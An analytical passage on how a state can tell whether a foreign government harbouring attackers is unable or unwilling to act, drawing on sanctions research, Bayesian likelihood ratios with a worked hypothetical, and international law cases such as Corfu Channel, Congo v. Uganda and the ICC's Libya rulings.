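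The results support the prediction about which states Washington punishes, but they are weak evidence of why it punishes them. Bapat and colleagues included sanctions with other stated purposes because a government may punish a suspected sponsor for another stated reason. They cite American sanctions on Syria over drug trafficking in the mid-1990s, although Syria was rarely described as important to that trade. But in their database, the United States is the main sender in only 20 cases of sanctions over drug trafficking or support for non-state actors. Most of the 164 impositions must therefore have had other official purposes, and many may have had nothing to do with terrorism.

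Two other results suggest the same thing. A recent change from democracy to dictatorship multiplied the odds of sanctions by four or five, which suggests that some sanctions punished coups. The number of attacks on American interests made no detectable difference. Bapat and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington responds to the strength of the foreign state and not to the harm done, but the same result would also be expected if the sanctions were a response to something other than the attacks.

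The income results also fit the explanation poorly. Because the published coefficients are rounded, they give only a range for the peak, about $6,000 to $18,000 per person in the first version. Pakistan, the paper's leading example of a middling state, was far poorer than that. The researchers also had no measure of which of the 85 countries were really sponsors, so their test cannot show that any of them was pretending.

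Sanctions aimed openly at the hosts of transnational terrorists have a poor record. Bapat and colleagues count 25 cases from 1945 to 2005 in which governments threatened such sanctions and 15 in which they imposed them. Only four of the 15 had a positive outcome, and all four also involved the threat or use of military force. The 15 cases may leave out some successes, because they exclude states that gave in to the threat of sanctions. Even so, a requesting state has little reason to expect that sanctions alone will make a sponsor stop pretending it cannot act.

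### Aid that ends when the problem ends

A state can gain from seeming unable to stop a group even if it has no sympathy for that group. In Bapat's model of American military aid, the host has little reason to defeat the group, so it might really be fighting while exaggerating how hard the fight is. This pretense is subtler than the sponsor's, and the host can cite real casualties as evidence for it.

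Bapat's model also explains why the United States might keep paying. A host that would lose its aid once the campaign ended has less reason to negotiate a settlement with the terrorists. The aid therefore helps keep the group out of power and preserves arrangements that suit the United States, even though it does not disarm the group. Bapat found support for these predictions in data on terrorist groups from 1997 to 2006.

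An outsider cannot assume from a long, inconclusive campaign that the host is deliberately stalling, because the aid may not work. *Negative Returns*, a study of 106 countries between 1986 and 2011, found that neither American military aid nor troop deployments improved local state capacity. More military aid was also associated with worse political institutions and more anti-American terrorism. After years of foreign help, one government might therefore still be unable to act, while another with the same record is prolonging its campaign for the money. Tying aid to visible steps, as Arsenault and Bacon propose, would at least reduce the reward for failure.

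### Why an attack hurts a strong leader more

Looking weak also protects a leader's reputation when an attack happens. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter 2002) models peace talks that extremists on one side want to wreck. The other side cannot easily see how hard the moderate leaders are trying to restrain their extremists, so it judges them largely by whether attacks occur. If it thinks the moderates are strong enough to prevent attacks, it takes an attack as a sign that they did not try. If it thinks they are weak, it learns little from an attack, because it expected some whatever they did. Extremists are therefore more likely to succeed when the moderates look strong.

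The Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s seem to fit. In September 1993 Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), signed the first Oslo peace accord with Israel. Hamas set off four bombs over the next two months, but both sides kept carrying out the accord. Arafat did not yet control the areas from which Hamas operated, and in a poll just before the signing, 75 percent of Israelis said they expected violence to increase.

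In January 1996 Arafat won 88 percent of the vote in the first Palestinian election. Hamas began a new bombing campaign the next month. This time Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and the Labor government that had negotiated the accords lost the election in May. Kydd and Walter write in *The Strategies of Terrorism* that Arafat's victory had suggested to Israelis that he could crack down on the violence but was unwilling to.

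The comparison does not isolate the effect of Arafat's apparent strength. The 1996 attacks were far deadlier than the 1993 attacks, which killed three Israelis, so their scale may explain much of the difference. The 1996 attacks also followed Israel's assassination of a Hamas bomb maker, and some observers saw them as revenge.

If Kydd and Walter are right, even an honest leader has a motive to play down his power. A leader who is trying hard but has a reputation for strength will get the blame for attacks he could not have prevented, so honest and dishonest leaders will both plead weakness. Kydd and Walter recommend outside monitors, who can report on a leader's efforts directly. The Wye agreement of 1998 gave that job to the CIA. Benjamin Netanyahu, the hard-line Israeli prime minister, signed it despite a series of Hamas attacks that year.

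### Where the sanctions model is too simple

Bapat and colleagues allow for only two kinds of state, sponsors and friendly hosts. This leaves out divided states and treats a state that merely tolerates a group as a sponsor. They justify the second choice by arguing that letting a group attack has the same result as ordering the attack. But tolerating a group is easier than sponsoring it, and that matters in their game. A state is too weak to be a plausible sponsor only if b is below k/p, where k is the cost of support. Since b is never less than 1, no state is weak enough to be above suspicion when k is smaller than p. For a state that only tolerates a gang, k is close to zero, because even a government that cannot police its own capital can phone a warehouse owner to warn of a raid.

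Sanctions would also work differently against a state that only tolerates a group. In the model, they help by draining the resources that a sponsor passes on to terrorists. A state that only tolerates terrorists passes on none, so sanctions would have to persuade it to stop tolerating them, and the model does not allow for that.

The game also ends after a single decision. Bapat and colleagues recognize that a sponsor may later abandon its terrorists, but they want to explain whether a government imposes sanctions at a particular moment. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, and an excuse can become less convincing each time it is used. India appeared to accept Pakistan's explanation after terrorists attacked its parliament in 2001, but not after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Repeated dealings can also help a state that is pretending, because it can arrest a few minor figures after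 each complaint and build a record of apparent effort.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone can see the foreign state's capacity. A sponsor in the middle range would gain by making its capacity look lower than 1.17, because the government never imposes sanctions below that level. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes a state that hid its strength. In the fall of 1950, China wanted to keep American-led forces from taking over North Korea. It secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country over mountain roads instead of displaying its army to deter them. Officers could shoot any soldier who moved while an aircraft was overhead. American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops, and a massive counterattack shattered the offensive they launched in late November.

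In Slantchev's model, a strong state might have reason to pretend to be weak. Showing its strength would win it better terms in negotiations, but if war came anyway, it would do better against an opponent that thought it weak and had not fully armed. A strong state will therefore sometimes make the same modest demands as a weak one, so a state that does not show strength may still be strong.

Hiding a police unit that knows how to seize computers should be far easier than hiding an army, but the secret may have to last longer. China had to hide its army only until the fighting began, while a host state that claims it cannot act may have to keep up the pretense for years, even as the same police solve cases that matter to the government.

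A state can also be strong in some areas and weak in others. Bapat and colleagues thought it "inconceivable" that al-Qaeda could have drawn on Saudi charities without the leadership's knowledge, given the kingdom's wealth and extensive intelligence network. But Byman found that the government did not oversee the charities.

### Weak governments that claim to be in control

The more familiar bluff is a weak government claiming to be strong, perhaps to deter an enemy, attract investors or win a place in negotiations. According to *Making Peace with the PLO*, the PLO's repeated promises to subdue Hamas and other radical groups were a key factor in Israel's decision to make the Oslo deal. Arafat did not yet govern the areas he was promising to control.

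A government can claim to be weak and strong at the same time, as Myanmar's junta did over the scam compounds. Saying it had limited authority on the border gave it an excuse for the compounds there, while saying it kept order elsewhere protected its claim to be governing the rest of the country.

A false claim of control can later hurt the government that made it. If the PLO could not stop Hamas, its promises made its inability harder for Israelis to believe, and each new bombing looked more like bad faith. A requesting state that believes such a claim may punish a government for failing to do something it was never able to do.

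## Which evidence separates the two

A government's statements about its own strength are weak evidence, because strong and weak governments both have reasons to misstate it. The requesting state needs to look for actions that a host would probably take if it were unable to act but not if it were pretending, or the reverse. Most of what it sees helps little, because continued attacks, a lack of arrests and a ministry that expresses regret are likely both when the host is sheltering the gang and when it cannot catch it.

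In *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, Fairfield and Charman (2022) warn against treating evidence as support for an explanation merely because it is consistent with it, since the evidence may fit a rival explanation just as well or better. They found that this mistake had led many scholars to overstate their case. Heuer (1999) gave CIA analysts similar advice in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not what the illness is.

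The chapter's main example, which uses invented evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he would not retaliate has no value as evidence, because he might say so whatever he was planning. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are useful evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to strike.

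### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75 percent probability that the host is unwilling. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the host is unwilling than if it is unable. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant to the choice between the two explanations (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Probabilism*, 2021).

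Nobody has a table of these ratios for governments. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, recommend imagining a world in which one explanation is true, asking how surprising the evidence would be there, and then doing the same for the rival explanation. One of their examples is John Howard's government in Australia, which resisted ratifying the Kyoto climate treaty and pointed out that the United States was not taking part. We would expect to hear this excuse if fear of other countries' free-riding holds governments back. If domestic business interests were behind the refusal, Howard might have given the same excuse, but he could also have said that the treaty would make energy too expensive. Fairfield and Charman therefore count the excuse as weak to moderate evidence for the free-riding explanation.

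The same reasoning applies to the interior ministry's letter about the warehouse. Suppose that 90 percent of hosts that could not act would send such a letter, as would 60 percent of unwilling hosts, and that the other unwilling hosts would refuse openly or promise an investigation. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds, so even odds that the host is unwilling fall to 2 to 3. The letter should make the hospitals' government only slightly more inclined to believe the ministry.

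### Street vendors and squatters

Alisha Holland faced a similar problem within countries. Many Latin American cities restrict unlicensed street vending but leave the vendors alone. The usual explanation is that the cities lack the money and trained officials to stop the vendors. Holland's *Forbearance* studies Bogotá, Lima and Santiago to distinguish politicians who are unable to enforce the law from those who are unwilling. Holland spent thirteen months in the three cities between 2011 and 2013 and interviewed roughly 75 local politicians and 200 officials.

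Holland (2015) predicts in *Voting for Forbearance* that enforcement will be uniformly weak where a government has too few staff or too little money. If enforcement is weak only where it would lose a politician votes, a general shortage cannot be the whole explanation.

In Santiago, Holland asked officials in 34 districts how many unlicensed vendors they had counted and how often they had called in the national police against them over the previous three months. Holland also collected figures on reported crimes and arrests. Poor districts carried out fewer operations against vendors, even accounting for the number of vendors and the district's budget, but police did not make fewer arrests for other crimes there. One police force serves the whole city, so a shortage of officers in poor districts should have reduced both operations and arrests. Holland urges substantial caution about these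 estimates because the sample was small.

From 2003, Bogotá's mayors drew their strongest support from poor voters, and operations against vendors fell sharply while the police budget grew (Holland, in *Why all the illegal street vending?*). One mayor, Luis Garzón, openly said he was "not going to tell the police to repress." In the interviews, more than two-thirds of local politicians said they avoided enforcement because of its "social costs". Officials in Santiago's poor districts expected a mayor to lose support by acting against vendors, while those in better-off districts expected a mayor to gain it. They also thought police corruption played little part, which weakens the rival explanation that vendors were bribing officers.

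Holland followed squatting through each stage, from the occupation of the land to the opening of a case and the eviction. Lima had about 4,500 illegal occupations in open court cases, and officials reported 212 evictions through legal channels. Those evictions cleared land belonging to the defense ministry, a private mining concession and a site reserved for a wholesale market. Evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead. Court cases took five to ten years, but squatters could still be removed when the land mattered enough.

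Holland had advantages that a requesting state lacks. Tolerating street vendors is popular with poor voters, so politicians were willing to admit it, whereas few governments will admit to sheltering a gang that attacks foreign hospitals. Holland could also compare dozens of districts, while a requesting state is usually dealing with one host and has to compare how that host handles different tasks. Holland also notes that governments can withdraw resources from an agency as a way of not enforcing the law, so even a real shortage may be deliberate.

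### The signs

A host's success at comparable tasks is often the best evidence available. If the interior ministry says it cannot seize the warehouse's computers but seized a newspaper's last month, its police know how to seize computers. An unwilling host could hide this evidence completely only by leaving its own cases unsolved too, and few governments would do that for the sake of a gang. It is easier to hide the capable unit or credit another agency. The comparison can also mislead honest observers. The newspaper's office may have been in the capital, with no militia guarding the road. Crimes with local victims have local witnesses, and a small force may have one good squad that is already working on a bombing. Outsiders may not know whether the ministry could reassign that squad in time.

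Refusing free help is suspicious because the help would remove the obstacle that the host complains of. The Philippines, which really did lack a law against computer crime, let American embassy representatives accompany its raid in the ILOVEYOU case. But a host may refuse for innocent reasons, such as fear that the technicians will spy on it or that voters will object to foreign police. How suspicious a refusal is depends on the offer. It is fairly normal to refuse foreigners access to the police network, but much harder to excuse refusing a list of the warehouse's internet addresses. An unwilling host can also fake cooperation by accepting help and wasting it, for instance by keeping the technicians in a hotel until the server logs expire, so acceptance should count for little until somebody has used the help.

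Action after foreign pressure suggests that the host had the means all along, especially if it comes quickly. The KNA militia started acting against the scam compounds about two days after Myanmar's junta gave the order in 2025, which is too little time for any government to train a detective force. When years pass between the pressure and the action, as they did in Greece, the host may have built the capacity in the meantime. Circumstances can also change by coincidence, as when Myanmar's army retook the border highway shortly before the crackdown. A foreign threat may itself enable a weak president to act, by providing an argument for overruling an obstructive general.

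A host state under pressure can easily stage a crackdown by demolishing empty buildings or arresting a few low-level helpers, so the requesting state should check whether the attacks stop. If the host fails to act even under severe pressure, that is some evidence that it cannot, as with Egypt's failure to stop the Gaza raids before 1956. The evidence is weaker if the host might value the attackers more than it fears the punishment.

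When suspects disappear just before a raid, someone may have warned them, but that person could have been a single clerk acting alone. There may also have been no warning at all. A computer was missing from the ILOVEYOU suspect's apartment, but the press had already reported that police were waiting for a warrant, so the occupants could have learned of the search from the news. A single failed raid is therefore weaker evidence of protection than a series of failed raids on one gang while raids on other gangs succeed, or a leak that nobody investigates. Officials who protect a gang can avoid leaving such evidence by never ordering a raid.

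Light sentences and quick releases show that the police could find and hold the suspect, but not that the government wanted the suspect free. The law may set a low maximum penalty or, as in the ILOVEYOU case, not cover the act at all. The judge may be independent, or the requesting state may have held back its best evidence to protect a source. The requesting state can compare the sentence with what the same courts give people who commit similar crimes against local victims. It should also check whether the host went on to investigate or charge the people it released, which the Palestinian Authority failed to do in 2001. A heavy sentence can also be a sham if the host quietly releases the convict six months later.

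Intercepted messages and insiders can provide direct evidence of what the other signs only suggest. If the deputy minister texts the police chief to leave the warehouse alone, the hospitals' government no longer has to infer the order from its effects. The message is more credible than a letter because the host did not mean outsiders to see it. But criminals boast of protectors they do not have, defectors may say what their new country wants to hear, and a rival government might forge a message to frame the host. Even a real message can mislead if the official who sent it was acting alone.

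A host that knows its telephones are tapped can pretend to be helpless on calls. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to ask whether the foreign authorities know about a source and could have manipulated it, and to record how easily someone could have faked each piece of evidence. It also warns against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, since good deception leaves few. But an analyst who treats every sign of weakness as a trick will never believe a host that is telling the truth.

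### A worked example

To use invented figures, suppose the hospitals' government starts with even odds that the host is unwilling or unable, and then learns three things. The police raided the warehouse, but the occupants knew they were coming and left with most of the machines. Officers caught two of the occupants on the road and let them go the next morning. The ministry then turned down an offer of technicians. The government's analysts judge the leak to be 3 times as probable if the host is unwilling as if it is unable, the release 4 times as probable, and the refusal 1.5 times.

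1 × 3 × 4 × 1.5 = 18

The odds are now 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent that the host is unwilling.

Multiplying the ratios in this way is correct only if, whichever explanation is true, one piece of evidence doesn't make the others more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trial in which the evidence failed this condition. A Los Angeles jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of a 1964 robbery partly because they matched a description that included a beard, a mustache, a blond woman and a ponytail. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of all the features and got 1 in 12 million, even though men with beards often have mustaches too. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction.

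In the warehouse case, the leak and the release may share a cause. An untrained police force might discuss its raid over an open radio and then fill in the arrest papers so badly that it has to free the suspects. The analysts had put the chance of a quick release at 80 percent if the host was unwilling and 20 percent if it was unable, which gives the ratio of 4. But the leak already makes it more likely that the police are untrained. Among unable hosts whose raids leak, the chance of a quick release might be 40 percent, so the ratio falls to 2.

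1 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. The correction nearly doubles the chance that an accusation would be wrong, from about 5 percent to 10 percent. Five newspapers that all quote one police officer likewise count as roughly one piece of evidence.

The starting odds also matter, though people often neglect them. If hosts like this one usually tell the truth, and the analysts begin at odds of 1 to 4 that it is pretending, the same evidence brings them only to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspect whose blood matches a stain at a crime scene, when 5 percent of unconnected people would match by chance. If the suspect had only a 1 percent chance of being the source before the test, the match raises that chance to about 17 percent, not the 95 percent that people are tempted to infer.

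Critics can fairly object that the analysts are guessing. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that precise figures might lead jurors to see their task as mechanical, and a foreign ministry could make the same mistake with its 90 percent. Fairfield and Charman accept that such judgments are partly subjective, but argue that setting them out lets other people see and dispute them. An official who thinks the release should have a ratio of 1, because the country's judges free everybody, can calculate that the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. The two sides then know they disagree about the judges and can check how the judges treat other suspects.

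### When the state is divided

The host in the example may have both the will and the means to act but lack control over its own police. The head of government may want the warehouse closed while a police commander sells warnings to its owner. If nobody can remove the commander in time, the government is unable to act despite having enough trained police. An analyst who does not consider this explanation will mistake the commander's behavior for the government's policy.

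The table adds this kind of divided state to the analysts' invented figures. The row for the release assumes the leak has already happened.

| Evidence | Probability if unwilling | Probability if short of means | Probability if divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants knew of the raid | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Police released the two men | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Ministry refused technicians | 45% | 30% | 30% |
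| All three together | 21.6% | 2.4% | 21.6% |

The leak is most likely in the divided state, because some officials there are making real attempts that others can betray. An unwilling government may never order a raid. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the evidence leaves a 47 percent chance that the host is unwilling, a 47 percent chance that it is divided and a 5 percent chance that it only lacks means. Unwillingness is still nine times as likely as a simple lack of means. But because a divided government also counts as unable, analysts who were 90 percent sure the government was unwilling should now think it slightly more likely than not that it is unable.

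To separate the two remaining explanations, the analysts need to know where the obstruction occurred and how the people above it responded. In *Enforcement Process Tracing*, Bozçağa and Holland (2018) developed a method for this kind of question by studying squatters in Colombia and building permits in Turkey. They follow enforcement decisions from one office to the next and compare the results with the statistical pattern expected under each explanation. A requesting state could trace its own requests in a similar way. If they stall for months in every office, along with everyone else's, the host probably lacks staff. If they move normally until they reach one commander's desk, the commander is the likely obstacle.

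The government's response to the commander is also evidence. If the analysts think a divided government is five times as likely as an unwilling one to dismiss the commander within a week, such a dismissal would shift the odds between those explanations from even to 5 to 1 in favor of division. An unwilling government could fake this sign by dismissing the commander and telling the successor to carry on, so the analysts would then have to see whether the next raid leaked too.

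### How sure a government needs to be

A probability does not settle what the requesting state should do. Let p be the probability that the host is unwilling, A the cost of accusing it wrongly and T the cost of trusting it wrongly. Accusing the host has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and trusting it has an expected cost of pT. The accusation is the better choice when pT is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when

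p > A / (A + T).

Legal theorists use this formula to think about criminal verdicts. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, applies it to a murder charge for which a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and gets a threshold of 10/11, about 91 percent. Günther also argues that a court's threshold should always be above one half, because a false conviction punishes someone who does not deserve it, while a false acquittal punishes nobody. That argument deliberately leaves out benefits such as deterring crime or locking up dangerous people. A requesting state's purpose is to stop the next attack, so it has to count such benefits, and its threshold can fall well below one half.

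The simple formula also assumes that a correct decision costs nothing. Sanctions usually reduce the requesting state's own trade as well, so for them T should be the net gain from acting correctly. This version gives the 94 percent threshold in the model of Bapat and colleagues.

Different responses to the same host require different levels of certainty. If imposing sanctions by mistake would do nine times as much harm as wrongly withholding them, the hospitals' government should hold off until it is 90 percent sure of its suspicion. A private demand that the head of government replace the police commander does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong. If wrongly withholding the demand would do four times as much harm as making it by mistake, the threshold is only 20 percent. At 47 percent, the hospitals' government should make the demand but not impose sanctions. If the state turned out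 to be divided, the demand might still help its leaders remove the person obstructing them.

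## How international law treats states that cannot or will not act

The hospitals' government can ask for a police commander's dismissal without a legal argument, but it needs one before it suspends a treaty with the host, breaks into the warehouse's servers or sends soldiers. Some of the rules it might rely on depend heavily on whether the host was unable or unwilling to act, and others treat the two alike.

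The most general rule is the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take the steps it reasonably can to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, not of result, because a state that makes a reasonable effort and fails has not broken it. This gives a reluctant state a legal motive, as well as a political one, to claim that it cannot act.

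### Albania's minefield

On October 22, 1946, British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed sailors. Albania said it had known nothing about the mines, but the International Court of Justice (1949), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held it responsible. The court relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

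Britain never proved who had laid the mines. A witness testified that he had seen two Yugoslav ships load mines and leave port a few days before the explosions, but the Court required more certainty for such a serious charge against a state. As a fallback, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever laid it.

The Court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, or to shift the burden of proof onto the state merely because an act happened there. But it held that a state cannot answer a complaint merely by pleading ignorance, and may have to explain, up to a point, what it did to find out. Because the state's control of its territory often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Such evidence has special weight when a series of linked facts leads to a single conclusion,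 though the inference must still leave no room for reasonable doubt. In terms of likelihood ratios, the Court wanted facts that would be very improbable if Albania's claim of ignorance were true.

Some of the evidence that Albania knew about the mines came from its own conduct. It watched the strait closely. Its lookouts had orders to report every movement, and its coastal guns had fired toward British cruisers in May. Both sides agreed that the mines were recent, so somebody had laid them while Albania was keeping this watch. After the British swept the channel in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about British ships in its waters but not about the minefield, although mines laid there without its consent would have been a serious violation of its sovereignty. Albania also held no inquiry into the explosions, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate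 them.

The Court also sent experts to the coast. They estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 meters from shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they tested whether a lookout post would notice a small, blacked-out motor ship. Observers heard it from 1,800 meters away and could still see it at about 1,900. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

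The court then considered what Albania could have done in time. If the minelayers had come on the last possible night, Albania might not have been able to notify all shipping before the explosions. But a lookout reported the approaching warships at about 1 p.m., and the first one hit a mine just before 3 p.m. The coastal authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships and did not try. Albania was responsible for failing to give the warning it could have given, even if it lacked the time to notify all shipping.

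Albania had pleaded ignorance rather than weakness, so the case did not settle how much a state with limited means must attempt. The Court's experts also worked on Albanian soil with Albanian officials present, which is access that a suspicious government rarely gets.

### Rebels beyond the government's reach

The Court faced a plea of weakness half a century later. In the mid-1990s, rebels based in the mountains of eastern Zaire were attacking Uganda. Zaire became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997, and Uganda launched a large military operation there the following year. When Congo sued, Uganda counterclaimed that successive Congolese governments had supported or at least tolerated the rebels. The International Court of Justice (2005) treated support and tolerance as separate questions.

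Uganda could not prove support. Most of its evidence was uncorroborated material from its own military intelligence, usually with no indication of the original source, and many of the statements were unsigned.

The Court could not conclude that Zaire's inaction amounted to tolerating anti-Ugandan groups, although Congo accepted that they had operated on its territory since at least 1986. The border region was more than 1,500 kilometers from the capital, and rebels against Zaire used it too. The Court found that neither Zaire nor Uganda had been in a position to put an end to the groups. Uganda had weakened its own claim that Zaire chose to leave the rebels alone by describing an almost complete absence of central government in the region during President Mobutu's 32 years in power.

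The Congolese government that took power in May 1997 had a stronger defense. It let Ugandan troops into the border area, joined them in operations against the rebels and signed a border security agreement in April 1998. The attacks continued, but the Court considered that the government had acted against the rebels without success. A weak host state can do little more to show that it is sincere than accept a foreign army's help.

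The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) records that the judges rejected Uganda's claim by 14 votes to three. Judge Tomka, one of the three, agreed in *Declaration of Judge Tomka* (2005) that Uganda had not proved that Zaire supported the rebels, but he thought Zaire had broken its duty by tolerating them. He argued that when harm comes from a state's territory, the state is presumed not to have been vigilant unless it shows that it made "all good efforts". Congo had given the Court no credible information about any effort before May 1997. In Tomka's view, the duty is no less strict where the terrain is difficult or the government is absent from a region.

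Kateka, another of the three, complained in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* that Congo's inability recurred throughout the judgment. In one passage, the majority read a report of Sudanese help for the rebels as a sign of Congo's "inability to control events along its border" rather than of its policy, and did not examine the report further.

Tomka's rule suits the problem of feigned inability better than the majority's, because the host is the one that knows what it tried. It is also compatible with the Corfu Channel ruling. There the Court refused to presume that a state *knew* of an activity, whereas Zaire's knowledge was not in dispute. But a government too weak to police a region may also be too weak to keep records of its attempts, so an honest host could lose because it cannot prove what it tried.

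The majority also asked whether Zaire could have ended the rebels' activities altogether, rather than whether it could have taken a smaller step, such as sharing what it knew. When a requesting state complains about a whole rebel movement, the other state can reply that nobody could have stopped it.

### A duty that some governments call voluntary

Neither case involved computers. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online. One is that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. Experts from 25 states, including the United States, China and Russia, explained the norms further in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021).

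On their reading, a host that knows of such an act, or receives a good-faith notice of it, should take "reasonable steps within its capacity" to end it, but does not have to monitor everything on its networks. The victim should notify the host. The host should acknowledge the notice, which does not mean agreeing with it, and help establish what happened. A host that lacks the capacity to act "may consider seeking assistance" from other states or from companies.

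That last phrase is weak because a host could plead incapacity, refuse every offer of help and still say it had considered the matter. The experts did see why a host might hesitate to accept help, since they added that states giving it should not use the opportunity to attack the host's systems or anyone else's.

Another of the norms covers attacks on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals. A host that receives an appropriate request should decide, as openly and quickly as it can, whether it has the means to help. The experts suggest standard forms for the reply, which could state what help is possible, on what terms and by when. The interior ministry's bare letter about the warehouse lacks the details such a form would require. If the ministry filled in the form, outsiders could check each entry, whether or not it was honest.

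Governments disagree about whether international law requires states to exercise due diligence online. Customary international law, which is unwritten, arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. *Due diligence*, a collection of official positions from CCDCOE, a cyber defense center linked to NATO, lists France, Germany, Japan and nine other states that treat due diligence online as a binding duty. The African Union took the same view in 2024. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom do not accept that such a rule exists yet. The United States says it has not found the state practice and belief in a legal obligation that would support one, although it believes a state notified of harmful activity must take reasonable steps. Canada is still studying the question.

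Britain argues that because states in the UN process chose to call the rule a non-binding norm, they can hardly have thought it was already binding. Israel objects that the duty developed largely in environmental law, where a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, while most of cyberspace is private and decentralized. Estonia counters that without the duty, injured states would be defenseless against attacks from other states' territory, particularly where nobody can prove that a government was behind them.

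Canada's description of the norm partly answers Israel's objection. A state with limited technical means would probably not be at fault for failing to notice an attack, but other states would expect it to respond once it knew about the attack.

The governments that accept the duty also differ over how far weakness excuses a host state. The African Union would require only measures that are feasible with a state's capacity and means. Austria uses an "objective" standard, the care reasonably expected of an average good government. It also says every state must build a minimum of cyber capacity. Under this approach, a state that deliberately kept its police untrained, as Greece once did, could be at fault for that choice even if it could not make an arrest today. Estonia would consider a state's political capacities as well as its technical and legal ones. This wording might excuse a government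 that fears a coup, even when its soldiers would have obeyed an order to act.

Austria also gives an example very close to the warehouse, in which a criminal group encrypts a foreign ministry's files and demands a ransom. The host state knows that the group is attacking others from its territory. The victim traces the activity and notifies the host, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria says this refusal violates the host's duty, even though nobody can show that the host was behind the attack.

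If Austria is right that the duty is legally binding, the victim may take countermeasures against a host that has broken it, as Denmark and Switzerland expressly say. If Britain is right that it is only a norm, breaking it does not by itself justify countermeasures, and the victim is limited to unfriendly acts that were lawful anyway, such as refusing visas. Even if the duty is binding, the victim has no case against a host that did its best. Italy says such a state cannot be liable for an attack it was ultimately unable to stop. The lawfulness of breaking into the warehouse's servers could therefore depend on whether the ministry's letter was true.

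### Two suspects in Libya

The statute of the International Criminal Court has separate tests for inability and unwillingness. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, so it has no general power over ransomware gangs. Under Article 17, it must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

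The signs of unwillingness concern motive. Judges look for proceedings meant to shield the suspect. They also look for unjustified delay and for proceedings that lack independence or impartiality, if these are inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. For inability, they ask whether the national justice system has wholly or substantially collapsed or is unavailable, and whether the state therefore cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or otherwise carry out the proceedings. A requesting state could ask much the same questions about a ransomware suspect, to distinguish a state that holds him but keeps adjourning his trial from one whose police cannot reach the town where he lives.

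Judges applied both tests to Libya after the 2011 uprising. The court wanted Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the overthrown ruler, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief, for crimes against humanity. Libya asked to try both men at home. In May 2013 the judges refused in Gaddafi's case. A militia in the town of Zintan was holding him, and the government had not managed to get him into its own custody. It also had trouble obtaining testimony and had not found him a lawyer.

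In October the same judges ruled the other way on al-Senussi. The government held him in Tripoli and had gathered a good deal of evidence. Libya was no safer than it had been in May, but its insecurity had not stopped this case. Al-Senussi had no lawyer either, though the judges thought he might still get one.

Within a single year, the judges therefore found Libya unable to try one man but able to try the other, even though it had one set of courts. The rulings are not perfectly comparable, because the judges also found that Libya had not shown it was investigating Gaddafi for the same conduct as the international court. The appeal judges upheld that finding in 2014 and did not need to decide whether Libya was unable to try him. But later events support the finding that it was unable. When a Tripoli court sentenced both men to death in 2015, the militia still held Gaddafi, so he had to be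 sentenced in his absence.

In this court, a state that wants to keep a case must prove with specific evidence that it is really pursuing it. Uganda, by contrast, had to prove what Zaire had failed to do. Placing the burden on the state that holds the files makes pretending harder, because a promise to investigate is weak evidence without witness statements and court orders. A requesting state can apply the same rule without a court by telling the host that it will believe in an investigation when it sees some of the file.

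Unwillingness has a narrow meaning in the statute, however. Al-Senussi's lawyers at the international court complained that Libya was treating him unfairly, but the appeal judges held that unfairness to a suspect does not normally show unwillingness, because the rule is mainly aimed at states that protect suspects. They said unfair treatment would show unwillingness only if the violations were so severe that the proceedings could provide no real justice.

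### Force on the host's territory

The "unwilling or unable" test uses similar words to decide whether a state may use force on another state's territory. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defense against an armed attack. The Charter does not say what a victim state may do when the attackers are a private group based in a state that did not send them. According to *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012), the victim state must first find out whether the host state is willing and able to deal with the threat. It may use force there only if the host is unwilling or unable, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate to suppress the threat.

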